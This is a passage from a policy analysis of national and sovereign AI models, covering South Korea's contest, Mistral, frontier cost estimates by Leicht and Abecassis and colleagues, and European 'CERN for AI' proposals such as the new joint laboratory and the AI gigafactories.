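| Chips | 4,000 for Large 4 | About 1,000 per team | 27,500 from June 2028 | About 4,000 for Apertus |
| Builder | Mistral | Three company-led teams | Noetra | Two universities and a computing centre |
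| Largest model | 1 trillion weights | 750 billion weights | None from Noetra yet | 70 billion weights |
| Access to weights | Open, under Mistral's own licence | Open to commercial use, as the teams proposed | Undecided | Open, with training data |
| Reported users | More than 125 large companies | No count for the models themselves | None yet | No reliable count |

Public funding is not closely related to how well the models perform. Mistral has the strongest model of the four and has relied mostly on private investors. But it started in 2023, before most of its rivals, and its September funding round was about as large as South Korea's planned frontier budget.

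### National languages and culture

The linguistic argument for national models is that much of the text on the internet is in English, so models are trained on far less Korean or Romansh. They may write these languages clumsily or lack information about the countries where people speak them. A national developer can collect more local text, hire local people to grade the model's answers, and decide how the model handles questions on which nations disagree, such as the ownership of Dokdo.

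Early tests did not favour national models, at least in widely spoken languages. *KMMLU* (Son and colleagues, 2024) tested 27 models on 35,030 multiple-choice questions from original Korean exams in 45 subjects. OpenAI's GPT-4 and HyperCLOVA X, which Naver built for Korean, both scored below 60%. The best publicly available model, trained mainly on English and Chinese, scored 50.5%, and smaller models made for Korean did far worse. General ability seems to have mattered more than the share of Korean in the training data. All of these models are now obsolete, and multiple-choice exams reveal little about how well a model writes.

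*Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether sovereign models serve their own populations as well as their promoters claim, using a new set of questions about users' social and cultural backgrounds. The models were useful for languages with little training data, but they did not always serve their populations as well as claimed. The paper also warns that governments that take the claim for granted may pay too little attention to safety.

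Switzerland's Apertus supports the case for building national models to serve small languages. Its developers reported that the larger version translated between German and Romansh, which only tens of thousands of people speak, better than Meta's Llama model of the same size, which was already well behind the best models. American companies have little commercial reason to work on Romansh, but they have more to work on Korean, Japanese and French, which each have tens of millions of speakers who can pay.

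The Korean contest points to a subtler advantage. LG's model came last on the international index but got the highest marks from the general public, 7.6 out of 10, compared with 5.7 for Motif, which came first on the index. Korean users evidently valued something the index doesn't measure, perhaps more natural Korean, speed or a clearer layout. The published scores cover only the four Korean entries, so it is unclear whether the same people would have preferred an American or Chinese model.

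Even where local training helps, a country may not need to pretrain its own model. Adapting an open one, as SK Telecom did for its A.X 4 series, costs far less. Mistral trained Large 4 on more than 160 languages, including every official language of the European Union, so a small European state could adapt it. Language is therefore a good reason to collect texts, write tests and adapt existing models, but a weak reason for each country to pay for a large model of its own.

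### Law and public services

Public bodies have needs that ordinary customers often don't. A tax office may have to keep records on computers in the country, explain how it reached a decision and run the same model for years without unexpected changes. It can meet these needs with any model whose weights it holds. A domestic developer can add knowledge of how the model was made, staff with security clearance and a contract under national law. Mistral sells Large 4 partly on its "clear lineage from inception to release".

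In a survey of French civil servants (modernisation.gouv.fr, *Perception des agents publics sur l'arrivée de l'IA au travail*, 2026), 89% of respondents already used AI at work and 55% used tools outside the official framework, so official information may be ending up with foreign companies. The survey may have attracted people who were already interested in AI, but even half that rate would be a security concern. The inspectorates recommended giving every public official a secure general-purpose assistant.

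This may be difficult, because respondents to the same survey named the tools' insufficient performance and quality as one of the three main obstacles. If the approved assistant is noticeably worse than the one on their own phones, some officials will keep using their phones, and the sovereign model will not protect the public data they enter there.

France has tested a chatbot for civil servants, DINUM's Assistant IA, on a modest scale. In its first six months, 10,000 users sent more than half a million messages and uploaded over 150,000 documents, according to numerique.gouv.fr's *L'Assistant IA*. That averages only about two messages per user per week, though some testers probably used it every day and many hardly at all. In mid-2026, the inspectorates still described it as a trial limited to 10,000 people, so France does not yet know whether the wider civil service would choose it over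 the alternatives.

### Domestic industry and skills

A national developer can keep profits, taxes and well-paid jobs in the country. Mistral is the clearest success so far. Franzen reports that its science team has grown from three researchers to roughly 300. Three years after its launch, the company is worth more than €21 billion. It operates in 20 countries, so it brings in money from abroad. But many of its shareholders are foreign, and it pays Nvidia for its chips, so part of the benefit leaves France.

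Customers in other industries may gain more than the developer does. A carmaker that can alter a model's weights can adapt it closely to its own designs without sending those designs to an outside company. Mistral's industrial shareholders, including ASML and Samsung, presumably see some value in this, as do Noetra's. A company can do the same with a Chinese open-weight model, but it would then depend on the developer for the next release. No programme has yet published evidence that its model raised domestic firms' productivity more than a foreign model would have.

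The evidence on skills is better. South Korean companies built eight of the world's notable AI models in 2025, the third-highest number after the United States and China, according to Stanford figures that Bae cited. SK Telecom went from a model with 519 billion weights in December 2025 to one with 688 billion by August, and its average score on 14 tests rose by 32 percentage points. An industry official told Nam that the contest had enlarged the pool of people who can do such work. It was a cheap way to train people, with chip rental of about $30 million per team for a round.

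Those skills are useful even if nobody uses the models. Engineers who have trained a large model can judge foreign products, fix flaws found in an open model, and build a replacement in an emergency. However, they can also leave for better-paid jobs in California. A contest that eliminates teams may damage what it is meant to build, because customers may take elimination as a sign of weak technology. Bae now says that South Korea should worry less about whom to eliminate and more about how to support more developers.

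### Who uses the models

Large user figures often count the people a company's services can reach, rather than those who use its model. SK Telecom (2025) promoted its A.X K1 model by citing a service base of 20 million users, many of whom may never have typed a question to the model. Upstage plans to reach the public through Daum, a web portal. Adding a model to a service that people already use is probably the quickest way to find users, but their use of it is little evidence that they would have chosen that model.

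Mistral has more than 125 large corporate customers, including Airbus and the British bank HSBC. They are stronger evidence because they could all have bought an American model. But large companies often pay for several suppliers, and the number of customers doesn't show how much of their work goes to Mistral. Price may be part of the attraction. Mistral charges $0.70 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $2.10 per million output tokens for Large 4, and customers with their own chips can run the model themselves.

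Elsewhere, foreign models dominate. DIGITIMES reports that Japanese companies increasingly rely on models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In South Korea, Bae has acknowledged that many workplaces use Chinese open-weight models, and wrote that the contest should next aim to produce AI that people in those workplaces choose, rather than gain a few more points on a benchmark (서, 2026). The contest's models are also open and have state support. Korean firms can control and adapt their own copy of either kind of model, so those that pick a Chinese one presumably find it better, cheaper or easier to use.

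A government can create some demand for a national model by buying it, as the French armed forces have done. It has much less influence over private firms, and a stronger national model could draw users away from a weaker one. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, expects that if South Korea's frontier programme succeeds, companies and public bodies will use its model and abandon the models from the contest.

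## What reaching the frontier would cost

South Korea plans to put $3.5 billion of public money into a model that might come close to China's best. Matching the best American models would cost far more, but estimates vary widely. In June 2026, Leicht estimated about $500 billion over four years. In their 2025 blueprint for a joint project, Abecassis and colleagues expected the infrastructure to cost tens of billions. The two estimates differ partly in the price of computing, but mostly in what a project would have to pay for besides training a model.

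### Leicht's $500 billion

Leicht doubts that governments will ever start such a project, but priced it to show what a serious attempt would involve. No single state could afford it, so a group of democracies would jointly fund and own the developer.

| Item | Cost over four years | What the money buys |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion | 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell class, drawing 5–6 gigawatts |
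| Public support | $80 billion | Help with electricity bills, compensation, payments to regions that host data centres |
| Staff | $65 billion | About 3,150 people, and the shares they give up by leaving American companies |
| Existing firms | $25 billion | Roughly half of the coalition's AI sector |
| Interim compute | $25 billion | Rented chips and public supercomputers until the new data centres open |
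| Power and grid | $13 billion | $10 billion for grids and power stations, $3 billion for electricity |
| Foreign AI agents | $3 billion | American coding agents for the first 18 months |

The items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion, which is consistent with the total. That total works out to $125 billion a year, about half a percent of the combined GDP of the EU, Canada and Australia, which Leicht thinks are the most likely to join. Britain spent a similar share of one year's GDP on its entire nuclear bomb programme up to the first test.

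Chips and data centres make up more than half the bill. Leicht's benchmark was the computing capacity one major American developer had already scheduled. A government project would need less capacity for inference because it would have few customers at first, but it might need more for research. Each chip would cost $92,000 to $100,000, including its share of the data centre. That is more than the big American cloud companies pay, because a newcomer would have to hire scarce construction experts and bid for chips in a crowded market.

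Some advocates of cheap models cite Chinese developers, whose final training runs in 2025 reportedly cost a few million dollars. Leicht calls such figures "wildly misleading" even if correct. A developer also needs chips for the experiments before the final run, for post-training, which has become much more expensive, and for the coding agents that do much of its work.

The staff budget looks generous. Its parts add up to $62.5 billion: $2.5 billion for perhaps seven founders, $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, $40 billion for 3,000 other technical staff, and $10 billion to replace the shares that recruits would forfeit. At Leicht's own rate of $5–8 million a year, the senior researchers would cost at most $4.8 billion over four years. The other staff would get more than $3 million a year each. Paying them $1 million a year would save $28 billion, but the project might not be able to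 hire them, because American companies pay partly in shares that could become very valuable and a government laboratory would have to offer cash instead. Leicht also wants people who have worked at the leading companies because they bring those companies' methods with them.

Other items are probably too low. Investors valued Mistral at more than €21 billion in September 2026, and buying it at that price would use up nearly all the money for acquisitions. The $3 billion for electricity would run the data centres at full power for about a year at $60 per megawatt-hour. The $25 billion for interim compute would last 20 months at the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic pays to rent one of xAI's clusters.

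The $80 billion for public support, which Leicht calls "a package of bribes", is a political expense rather than an engineering one. Without it, the project would cost $406–431 billion. Leicht includes it because the project would take years to show results, while voters would quickly notice higher electricity prices and might come to fear AI itself.

Leicht calls the total a "rough approximation", disclaims expertise in chips and data centres, and claims only to have the right order of magnitude. Read literally, that allows anything from about $160 billion to $1.6 trillion. The estimate covers only reaching the frontier. If all went well, the project might deploy a frontier model within two years of its launch, and Leicht expects that model to be competitive for about three months. The governments would then have to keep paying to stay there, though they would also own a potentially very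 valuable company.

### The blueprint's case

Abecassis and colleagues argue that middle powers can build a competitive model for much less. They rely most on pooling compute, which would let the members split the fixed cost of training. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a companion article, compares this to states writing a book together and each printing its own copies.

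The blueprint relies on machines that European governments have already bought or promised: Jupiter, a German supercomputer with 24,000 AI chips; Alice Recoque, a French one due in 2026; and five EU "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. Together they would have a little over half a million chips, about a sixth of Leicht's 3 million.

That timetable has slipped. Alice Recoque will now arrive in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). The EU did not invite bids for the gigafactories, which now number seven, until 30 July 2026, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). The gigafactories are unlikely to have half a million chips running by the end of 2027, and those chips would be spread across several countries. Developers can split a training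 run between distant sites, but Abecassis and colleagues accept that a single large site still performs better.

The blueprint's next two arguments for a joint project are that it would pool researchers and data. The blueprint doesn't estimate the cost of either, although both would be expensive. Its fourth argument is that a joint project need not match American spending if it bets on promising methods that depend less on scale. It points out that DeepSeek and Mistral came fairly close to the leaders while spending less.

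Abecassis and colleagues' last argument is that valuable industries want AI they can control and rely on, and that states with strong data protection and courts are well placed to supply it. Meeting this demand could bring in revenue, though it would not make a model cheaper to build. They don't estimate how much customers would pay for reliability, and American companies can sell it too.

The blueprint's cost projections start from two American figures for 2025. Training xAI's Grok 4 cost about $480 million, and the cluster behind Grok 3 cost about $3 billion. Past growth rates then give

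training run = $0.48 billion × 2.4ᵗ

cluster = $3 billion × 1.9ᵗ

where t is the number of years after 2025. A leading training run would therefore cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and a leading cluster $5.7 billion and $20.6 billion. A coalition that bought a leading cluster every year from 2025 to 2028 would spend about $40 billion, a seventh of Leicht's allowance for chips and data centres.

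The blueprint's cost estimate is low for several reasons. Each figure covers one run or one cluster, though a leading developer may pay for several in a year. The figures leave out researchers' pay and the cost of serving users. The blueprint also assumes that the United States will keep selling chips to the project, though Leicht expects it might not. Finally, the blueprint aims only for a model "at or near the frontier", and it acknowledges that keeping up as the frontier moves would probably take much more money.

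Abecassis and colleagues warn that the underlying data is unreliable and cite higher forecasts. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in 2024 that a single training run would cost $5–10 billion by 2026, at least four times their projection for that year.

### What the leading developers spend

Accounts for 2026 suggest that the blueprint's figures are much too low for a whole programme. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That exceeds the blueprint's full price of $5.7 billion for a leading cluster. Much of Anthropic's compute serves customers, and a joint project could do without most of that at first. But even if only a quarter of the spending went on training and research, Anthropic would have spent on them at an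 annual rate of about $4.5 billion, three times the annual cost of the blueprint's cluster if it lasted four years.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's operating expenses then rose from $10.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.5 billion in the third. Four years at the third-quarter rate would cost $280 billion, a little over half of Leicht's total. But Anthropic expects its spending to grow. It has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, most of it on compute and infrastructure.

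The accounts also support Leicht's view that a newcomer would pay more. Anthropic attributes its third-quarter operating loss mainly to compute it bought at short notice, which it says costs "significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts. A joint project would have to buy at short notice until its own data centres opened.

OpenAI spends even more. In 2025 it spent $34 billion on revenue of $13 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). It expected revenue of about $36 billion in 2026, and The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that it will use up $45 billion in cash on top of that revenue. This implies total spending of about $80 billion for the year.

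OpenAI's plans have grown too. In February 2026 it gave investors a target of around $600 billion for compute by 2030. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that a private presentation in July put compute and infrastructure for 2026 to 2030 at about $856 billion, but adds that the two figures may not cover quite the same things. If they are comparable, the plan grew by 43% in five months. A 43% increase in Leicht's largest item would raise the total to between $604 billion and $640 billion.

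Unlike a government project, the companies have customers who pay many of their bills. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter and an operating loss of $567 million. OpenAI's quarterly loss was much larger, at $13.5 billion, according to Financial Times figures cited in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). Partners finance much of OpenAI's construction. A joint project would have few customers until it had a competitive model, so taxpayers would bear nearly all of its early cost.

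Leicht's estimate therefore looks reasonable for a project that aims to match these companies by 2030. It is probably too high for one that only aims to match the best model of 2026, but that project's model would no longer be at the frontier by the time it was ready.

### The arithmetic of scale

On 2 December 2026, seven EU states and the European Commission launched a joint laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative. The member states plan to give it 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years, according to the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). It will have more than €1 billion in initial funding, including €800 million from private partners. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that it should begin work in the second quarter of 2027.

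The laboratory's yearly allowance of 100 million GPU-hours is equivalent to about 11,400 chips running non-stop for a year. That is 0.38% of Leicht's 3 million chips, which together would use the whole allowance in 33 hours.

The allowance is large by European standards. An earlier EU-backed model project, OpenEuroLLM (2025), announced a grant of just over 10 million GPU-hours across four supercomputers.

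| Project | GPU-hours | Chips running non-stop for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Upstage, training Solar Open2 | 2 million | about 230 |
| Mistral, pretraining Large 4 | nearly 6 million | about 670 |
| OpenEuroLLM, whole grant | over 10 million | about 1,150 |
| Joint European laboratory, each year | 100 million | about 11,400 |
| Leicht's project, each year at full size | 26 billion | 3 million |

The joint laboratory could train more than a dozen models of Large 4's size every year if it did nothing else. It could also train a model that passes California's threshold for a frontier model, which takes about 28 million GPU-hours if each GPU does 10<sup>15</sup> useful calculations per second. But many chips in Europe's public supercomputers are older and too slow to reach that rate, and the laboratory would also need compute for experiments.

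At Leicht's price, a chip that runs for four years costs about $2.70 an hour, so the yearly allowance is worth about $270 million. Even if the allowance is in addition to the €1 billion, the laboratory will have resources worth about $2.5 billion over five years, half a percent of what Leicht thinks a frontier project needs over four.

Other European schemes are smaller. The EU's Frontier AI Grand Challenge offers the winner up to 2.5% of the capacity of the EU's supercomputer network for a year, to train a model with at least 400 billion parameters. FCT, Portugal's science funding agency, appears to exaggerate when it describes this as comparable to what developers of the world's most advanced models use. Even if the network had 100,000 AI chips, the winner would get the equivalent of at most 2,500 for a year, or about 22 million GPU-hours. That is more than three times what Mistral used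 to pretrain Large 4, but less than 0.1% of what Leicht's 3 million chips could do in a year.

### The fast-follower's dilemma

Leicht argues that whatever the United States does, it makes little sense for a government to support a fast-follower, a developer that aims to stay a fixed, short time behind the frontier, even though this would save most of the cost of reaching the frontier. If the United States withholds its best models, and those models decide economic and military contests, a second-best model doesn't help much. The follower would also find it harder to keep up, because it could not distil the leaders' models or even see what the leaders had achieved, and the leaders' better coding agents would speed up their research. If access stays open, a government can buy a better model for far less than it would cost to build a worse one, and spend the difference on putting AI to use.

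Abecassis and colleagues reject fast-following too. They argue that followers lack the revenue that leaders can put into further development, that weaker models make the whole economy less efficient, and that a follower would need subsidies indefinitely. But their examples of doing more with fewer resources, DeepSeek and Mistral, are followers, and a project with their budget is more likely to become another follower than to reach the frontier.

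One reply to Leicht is that a government has to decide before it knows what the United States will do. A developer takes years to build, so a follower is a form of insurance. It is worth its cost if

p × L × (r − r₀) > C

where p is the chance of a cut-off in a given year, L is the loss it would cause, r is the share of that loss the follower's model would prevent, r₀ is the share that existing open-weight models would prevent anyway, and C is the follower's yearly cost. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a coalition faces a 5% chance of losing $200 billion and that its own model would prevent 60% of the loss. If it had no other substitute, the model would be worth $6 billion a year. If free Chinese models would prevent 50%, the coalition's own model would be worth only $1 billion a year. The insurance argument therefore depends heavily on whether governments are willing to use Chinese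 models in an emergency.

A follower may also have value that the formula leaves out. Abecassis and colleagues point out that a project that missed the frontier would still leave behind trained people, datasets and data centres. Leicht, though, thinks such a project is not worth pursuing as a response to the threat of a cut-off.

Another reply is that having a follower model gives a state bargaining power. A supplier cannot demand more, in money or political concessions, than its customer would lose by switching to the next-best model. Leicht concedes that followers weaken American companies' leverage "a bit", and Abecassis and colleagues expect a joint model to strengthen the participating states in negotiations over AI. But Chinese open-weight models already limit what American suppliers can demand. A European follower would limit it further only if its model were better than the Chinese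 ones or if its customers refused to use Chinese models. Neither Leicht nor the blueprint gives an example of a state that won better access to American models because it had its own model.

There is less disagreement about secure uses. Leicht accepts that a domestic company whose models trail the frontier is useful for work on secret data that does not need the best model, and thinks governments should encourage such companies through ordinary economic policy. Leicht objects to a large public project that promises a frontier model but produces one that trails the frontier.

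The record of open-weight developers is harder to reconcile with Leicht's argument. In November 2025 the blueprint estimated that released open models were more than six months behind closed ones, though only three months behind in some abilities. In 2026 Chinese developers stayed about three to four months behind the leaders with far less compute.

Followers kept up while they had access to the leading models and could learn from their answers. The suspension of Fable 5 lasted 18 days, which was too short to show whether followers could keep up without that access.

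Leicht's two cases leave out the situation that most resembles 2026, in which selected customers get the strongest models first and everyone else waits. If the wait is six months, a follower three months behind has a better model than its government can buy, but a follower a year behind does not. A government that pays for a follower would therefore need to know how short a lag that follower can achieve. Mistral and the South Korean teams have not yet matched Moonshot.

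### The bet on new architectures

A new kind of model that needed far less compute would make most of these sums irrelevant. Today's leading models share much the same basic design, and developers have improved them largely by adding compute and data. Abecassis and colleagues think further progress, for example in reasoning, may require new algorithms instead. They would fund many small exploratory projects and a few large training runs.

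European governments are already making this bet. The joint laboratory titles its research plans "Beyond Large Language Models" and aims at projects that are too slow for venture capital and need too much compute for universities. SPRIND, Germany's agency for breakthrough innovation, is running a €125 million competition to find new types of model and more efficient ways to train them. It planned to fund ten teams from July 2026, with two years of compute and support, and hopes to produce three frontier laboratories. An equal share would be €12.5 million per team. At Leicht's price for chips, that would pay for roughly the compute Mistral used to pretrain Large 4, with nothing left for salaries.

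Leicht considers such projects worthwhile as part of a wider portfolio but calls them "long shots". Researchers may not find a better design, or any they find may be weak at the tasks that matter most. If a better design exists, a company with more chips and researchers seems more likely to find it. Leicht names two laboratories that are trying, Ami and LawZero. Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the blueprint, founded LawZero.

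Even a successful search might not close the gap for long. A developer with Leicht's 3 million chips would have about 260 times as many as the joint European laboratory, so the laboratory could match it only with a method that made each GPU-hour at least that many times as productive. Once the developer adopted the same method, it would be about 260 times ahead again. It would probably do so quickly, because researchers take ideas with them when they change jobs. The European laboratory also plans to practise open science, so it would presumably publish the method itself.

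A discovery would help more if extra chips did little to improve the new kind of model, or if that model's main advantage were reliability rather than general ability. A coalition could then compete without matching American spending. DeepSeek's and Mistral's savings are weaker evidence than they seem, since both companies refined the existing design and remained behind the leaders.

The joint laboratory would cost half a percent of Leicht's $500 billion budget. If success brought the same benefits, the laboratory would be as good a bet as his project even if it were 200 times less likely to succeed. But a government can't rely on it for protection against a cut-off, because nobody can say when, or whether, the research will produce a model that a ministry could use.

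## Pooling research: the CERN model

The joint laboratory that seven EU states and the European Commission launched on 2 December 2026 follows an idea almost ten years old. The idea's advocates want Europe to do for AI what it did for particle physics in the 1950s, when twelve states founded CERN, a shared laboratory near Geneva, to build machines that none of them would have paid for alone. People have used the phrase "CERN for AI" for several quite different projects, whose prospects depend partly on how closely they resemble CERN.

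### How CERN works

The founding states signed CERN's treaty in 1953, and it took effect a year later. CERN now has 25 member states. Each has one vote on the council that sets the research programme and the budget, though it can send two delegates, usually an official and a scientist. Most decisions need a simple majority and the budget needs two-thirds, so no state can block the budget alone.

Members pay in proportion to their national income. State i pays

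contribution = B × Yᵢ / (Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Yₙ)

where B is the total that the members pay in a year and Yᵢ is the state's average net national income over three recent years. B is roughly 1.2 billion Swiss francs (about €1.3 billion), and Germany, the largest economy, pays about a fifth of it. The members can disagree about the size of B, but they don't have to negotiate each state's share every year.

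CERN's main machine is the Large Hadron Collider, which smashes protons together in a 27-kilometre ring under France and Switzerland. The collider itself cost about 4.3 billion Swiss francs. CERN's council approved it in 1994 and it first ran in 2008, so CERN could spread the cost over many years of a fairly steady budget. A bank loan and contributions from non-members such as the United States and Japan also helped. The collider's proposed successor would cost about 15 billion Swiss francs.

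CERN employs about 2,700 people, but more than 12,000 scientists use its machines, and their home universities pay most of them. CERN's founding treaty requires it to publish its results and to have "no concern with work for military requirements".

These rules were acceptable because the members had little to lose by sharing. Newly discovered particles had no commercial or military use. Early plans included a shared nuclear reactor, but reactors had both uses, and the founders settled on accelerators. The members also had reason to work together because no single European state could afford an accelerator that could compete with the American ones, and Europe's physicists were leaving for the United States, where the best machines were.

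The joint uranium enrichment plant that six European states discussed in 1956 and 1957 had none of these advantages. Five of the six were founding members of CERN, so they knew how to run a laboratory together, but enriched uranium was valuable to armies and power companies. The United States, which had encouraged CERN, undercut the plant.

### Four versions of the idea

In a 2017 *New York Times* article, the American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made one of the first proposals for a CERN for AI. He argued that university laboratories were too small to solve the hard problems in AI and that companies had too little reason to share what they learned. He said an international project on CERN's scale could teach machines to read with understanding, and the results would belong to everyone. A year later Holger Hoos and other European researchers founded CLAIRE, a network of AI laboratories.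 They asked for a central hub with first-rate computers, linked to existing research centres across Europe.

Other groups used the CERN name for different purposes. In 2023 LAION, a German non-profit that publishes training data, petitioned governments for a public supercomputer with about 100,000 AI chips on which researchers could build open models. The same year, a group that included Google DeepMind staff suggested an international "AI Safety Project", modelled on CERN, to give safety researchers computing capacity and access to the leading companies' models.

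In July 2024, Ursula von der Leyen, seeking a second term as president of the European Commission, promised a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does. She did not specify whether the council would train models, give out grants or run computers.

The most ambitious version comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. In its first report on the subject, it proposed infrastructure that Europe could use to build its own frontier models. It expected the project to support start-ups, keep researchers in Europe and help governments respond to threats such as cyberwarfare. It also called the safety of frontier AI an unsolved scientific problem that Europe should not leave to foreign companies.

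| Version | What states would share | What they would get | Proposal or example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open science | Researchers and computers | Published findings and open models | Marcus, CLAIRE |
| Safety research | Computers and access to leading models | Ways to test and control AI | The "AI Safety Project" |
| Shared compute | Data centres | Computing time for separate projects | The EU's AI factories |
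| Frontier developer | Money, staff and confidential research | A model that competes with the best | Centre for Future Generations |

An organisation could combine some of these, but a frontier developer and an open laboratory need different rules. If a frontier developer published its methods as an open laboratory does, it would be giving them to competitors with more chips. In a follow-up, the Centre for Future Generations suggested tiered membership, so that more states could join later without all of them seeing sensitive technology. CERN doesn't restrict access in this way, because it publishes its physics results for everyone.

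The follow-up also proposed a different legal form, the Joint Undertaking, a partnership that the EU can set up under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The Good Lobby, a non-profit, recommended this form in a legal analysis commissioned by the Centre. The EU's supercomputer programme, EuroHPC, is already a Joint Undertaking. This form would not require governments to agree a new treaty, and it would still let the project operate somewhat like a start-up.

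The versions also differ in cost. A network of laboratories can start with tens of millions of euros, but the Centre put its project at €30–35 billion over the first three years. That is about €11 billion a year, or eight times CERN's annual budget. Jakob Uszkoreit, who co-invented the transformer design behind today's language models, wants €50 billion for a European effort, according to *KI-Pionier Uszkoreit will europäische KI bauen* (2026).

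### Research networks and shared models

The Commission first responded to von der Leyen's promise with a small pilot called RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe), launched in November 2025 with about €107 million from the EU's research budget. RAISE is a "virtual institute" with no central laboratory. It funds networks of researchers and doctoral students and helps scientists get computing time. It aims to help scientists in fields such as medicine and climate research use AI, and to improve AI itself.

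Before the pilot began, the Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI* argued that scientists' slow adoption of AI was a symptom of Europe's lack of trustworthy AI of its own. RAISE mostly addresses adoption. It can help a chemist in Lisbon use a model, but it doesn't give Europe more control over which models exist.

The closest thing to a CERN experiment in AI so far is probably BLOOM, a language model that more than 1,000 volunteers from dozens of countries built in 2021 and 2022. The New York company Hugging Face coordinated them, and the French state provided about a million GPU-hours on its Jean Zay supercomputer. The volunteers published the model, much of its training data and an account of what went wrong.

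BLOOM had 176 billion parameters, almost the same as OpenAI's GPT-3, and could write in 46 languages. But GPT-3 was already two years old when BLOOM was released, and BLOOM scored lower than GPT-3 on Stanford's English tests. ChatGPT came out four months later. The project showed that a large, open collaboration can train a big model without a company in charge, but also that the result can be far behind companies' models by the time it is finished.

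European consortia then concentrated on smaller models that covered the EU's languages. In November 2024 the German project OpenGPT-X released Teuken-7B, with 7 billion weights and support for all 24 official EU languages. In December a group that included universities in Lisbon and Edinburgh released EuroLLM-9B, which it had trained on about 4 trillion tokens using 400 Nvidia chips in Barcelona. The group reported that it was the best open European model of its size. But the model was limited by its size, and Mistral's Large 4 has more than 100 times as many weights.

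OpenEuroLLM was supposed to bring this scattered work together. Led by Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague, it began in February 2025 with 20 universities, companies and computing centres. The budget was €37.4 million over three years, of which the EU provided €20.6 million. In its first year the project published small reference models and data rather than a large model for general use. These are useful to other developers, particularly those working in languages that American companies neglect, but a ministry could not use them in place of a frontier model.

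If the 20 partners shared the budget equally, each would get about €620,000 a year, enough for a handful of researchers. A project can do good science this way, but the arrangement is poorly suited to engineering in which one team has to make thousands of connected decisions within a few months. CERN avoids the problem by having its own staff build and run the accelerator, while the universities design experiments around it.

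Organizations can pool research without involving governments or sharing a site. The AI Alliance, an association that IBM and Meta founded with universities and other companies in 2023, promotes collaboration across borders through its Project Tapestry. Partners who can't send their data abroad can still train a model together through federated training. Each site trains a copy of the model on its own data. The sites periodically exchange the changes to their weights, average them and continue from the result, so the data never leaves the country.

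The method needs much less communication than ordinary training, in which the chips exchange results after every step. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used a similar approach to train a 10-billion-weight model using computers on three continents. The method suits states that want to keep control of their data, but ten partners with small clusters still have only ten small clusters' worth of compute.

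### AI factories and gigafactories

The EU has put much more money into shared computers than into shared research. It has 19 "AI factories", which are public supercomputers with staff who help universities and companies use them. One of the newest, Finland's LUMI AI Factory, will cost €387.8 million and should open in 2027 with processors and AI chips from the American company AMD (Rißka, *LUMI AI Factory*).

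AI factories are the part of the European effort most like CERN, since researchers from many countries apply for time on machines that governments bought together. But at CERN, the users work on the same few questions with the same detectors. The users of an AI factory might include a start-up building a legal chatbot and a university modelling proteins, and they are not required to combine their results.

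Each of the seven planned gigafactories is supposed to have at least 100,000 chips. *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) reports that this would make each one about four times as powerful as the data centres now running in the EU. The comparison is presumably with the largest of those centres, since the German supercomputer Jupiter has 24,000 chips and most of the others have far fewer.

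News reports on the July 2026 call for bids gave four different sums, which measure different things:

- About €30 billion is the total investment the Commission hopes for.
- €10 billion of that is public money on offer, which the Commission wants to attract another €20 billion from private investors, according to McNeil.
- €5 billion is the part that comes from Brussels, according to Loupia (2026), in *IA : Bruxelles débloque 5 milliards d’euros pour rattraper Washington et Pékin*. The rest of the public money would presumably come from national governments, 18 of which support the call.
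- About €1 billion is all that anyone had actually committed when bidding opened, according to Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*.

Even the full €30 billion may not be enough. Spread across seven sites with 100,000 chips each, it comes to about €43,000 ($49,000) per chip, including the chip's share of the building. The policy writer Anton Leicht budgets $92,000 to $100,000 per chip for a frontier project. At that price, the money would buy roughly 350,000 chips, half of what the EU has planned. The bidders may hope to pay less than Leicht assumes or choose cheaper chips.

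The gigafactories also differ from CERN in their ownership. Companies will bid to build and run them, and private investors would provide two-thirds of the money, so much of the capacity will have to earn a return. A public research project would compete with paying customers for that capacity unless governments reserved a share. Stan points out that the gigafactories will still use American chips.

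### The European Future AI Initiative

The new laboratory is meant to be a single research organisation with its own staff and goals, which the other schemes lack. It appears to have grown out of the European Frontier AI Initiative, which France, Germany and the Commission announced in November 2025. The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative* describes the initiative as a planned public-private non-profit that would launch in the first quarter of 2026 and become the world's best-funded non-profit frontier AI initiative.

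The project missed that launch date. In February 2026 it still had no agreed funding, location or leader, according to *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (Bertuzzi, 2026). When it launched in December, its name had changed from "Frontier" to "Future", and Finland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland had joined the two original states. Work is expected to start in the second quarter of 2027.

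By the Centre's reckoning, the cost of developing a frontier model grows 3.5-fold every year. At that rate, the cost more than doubled during the eight-month delay between the end of March and the launch.

#### Members and legal form

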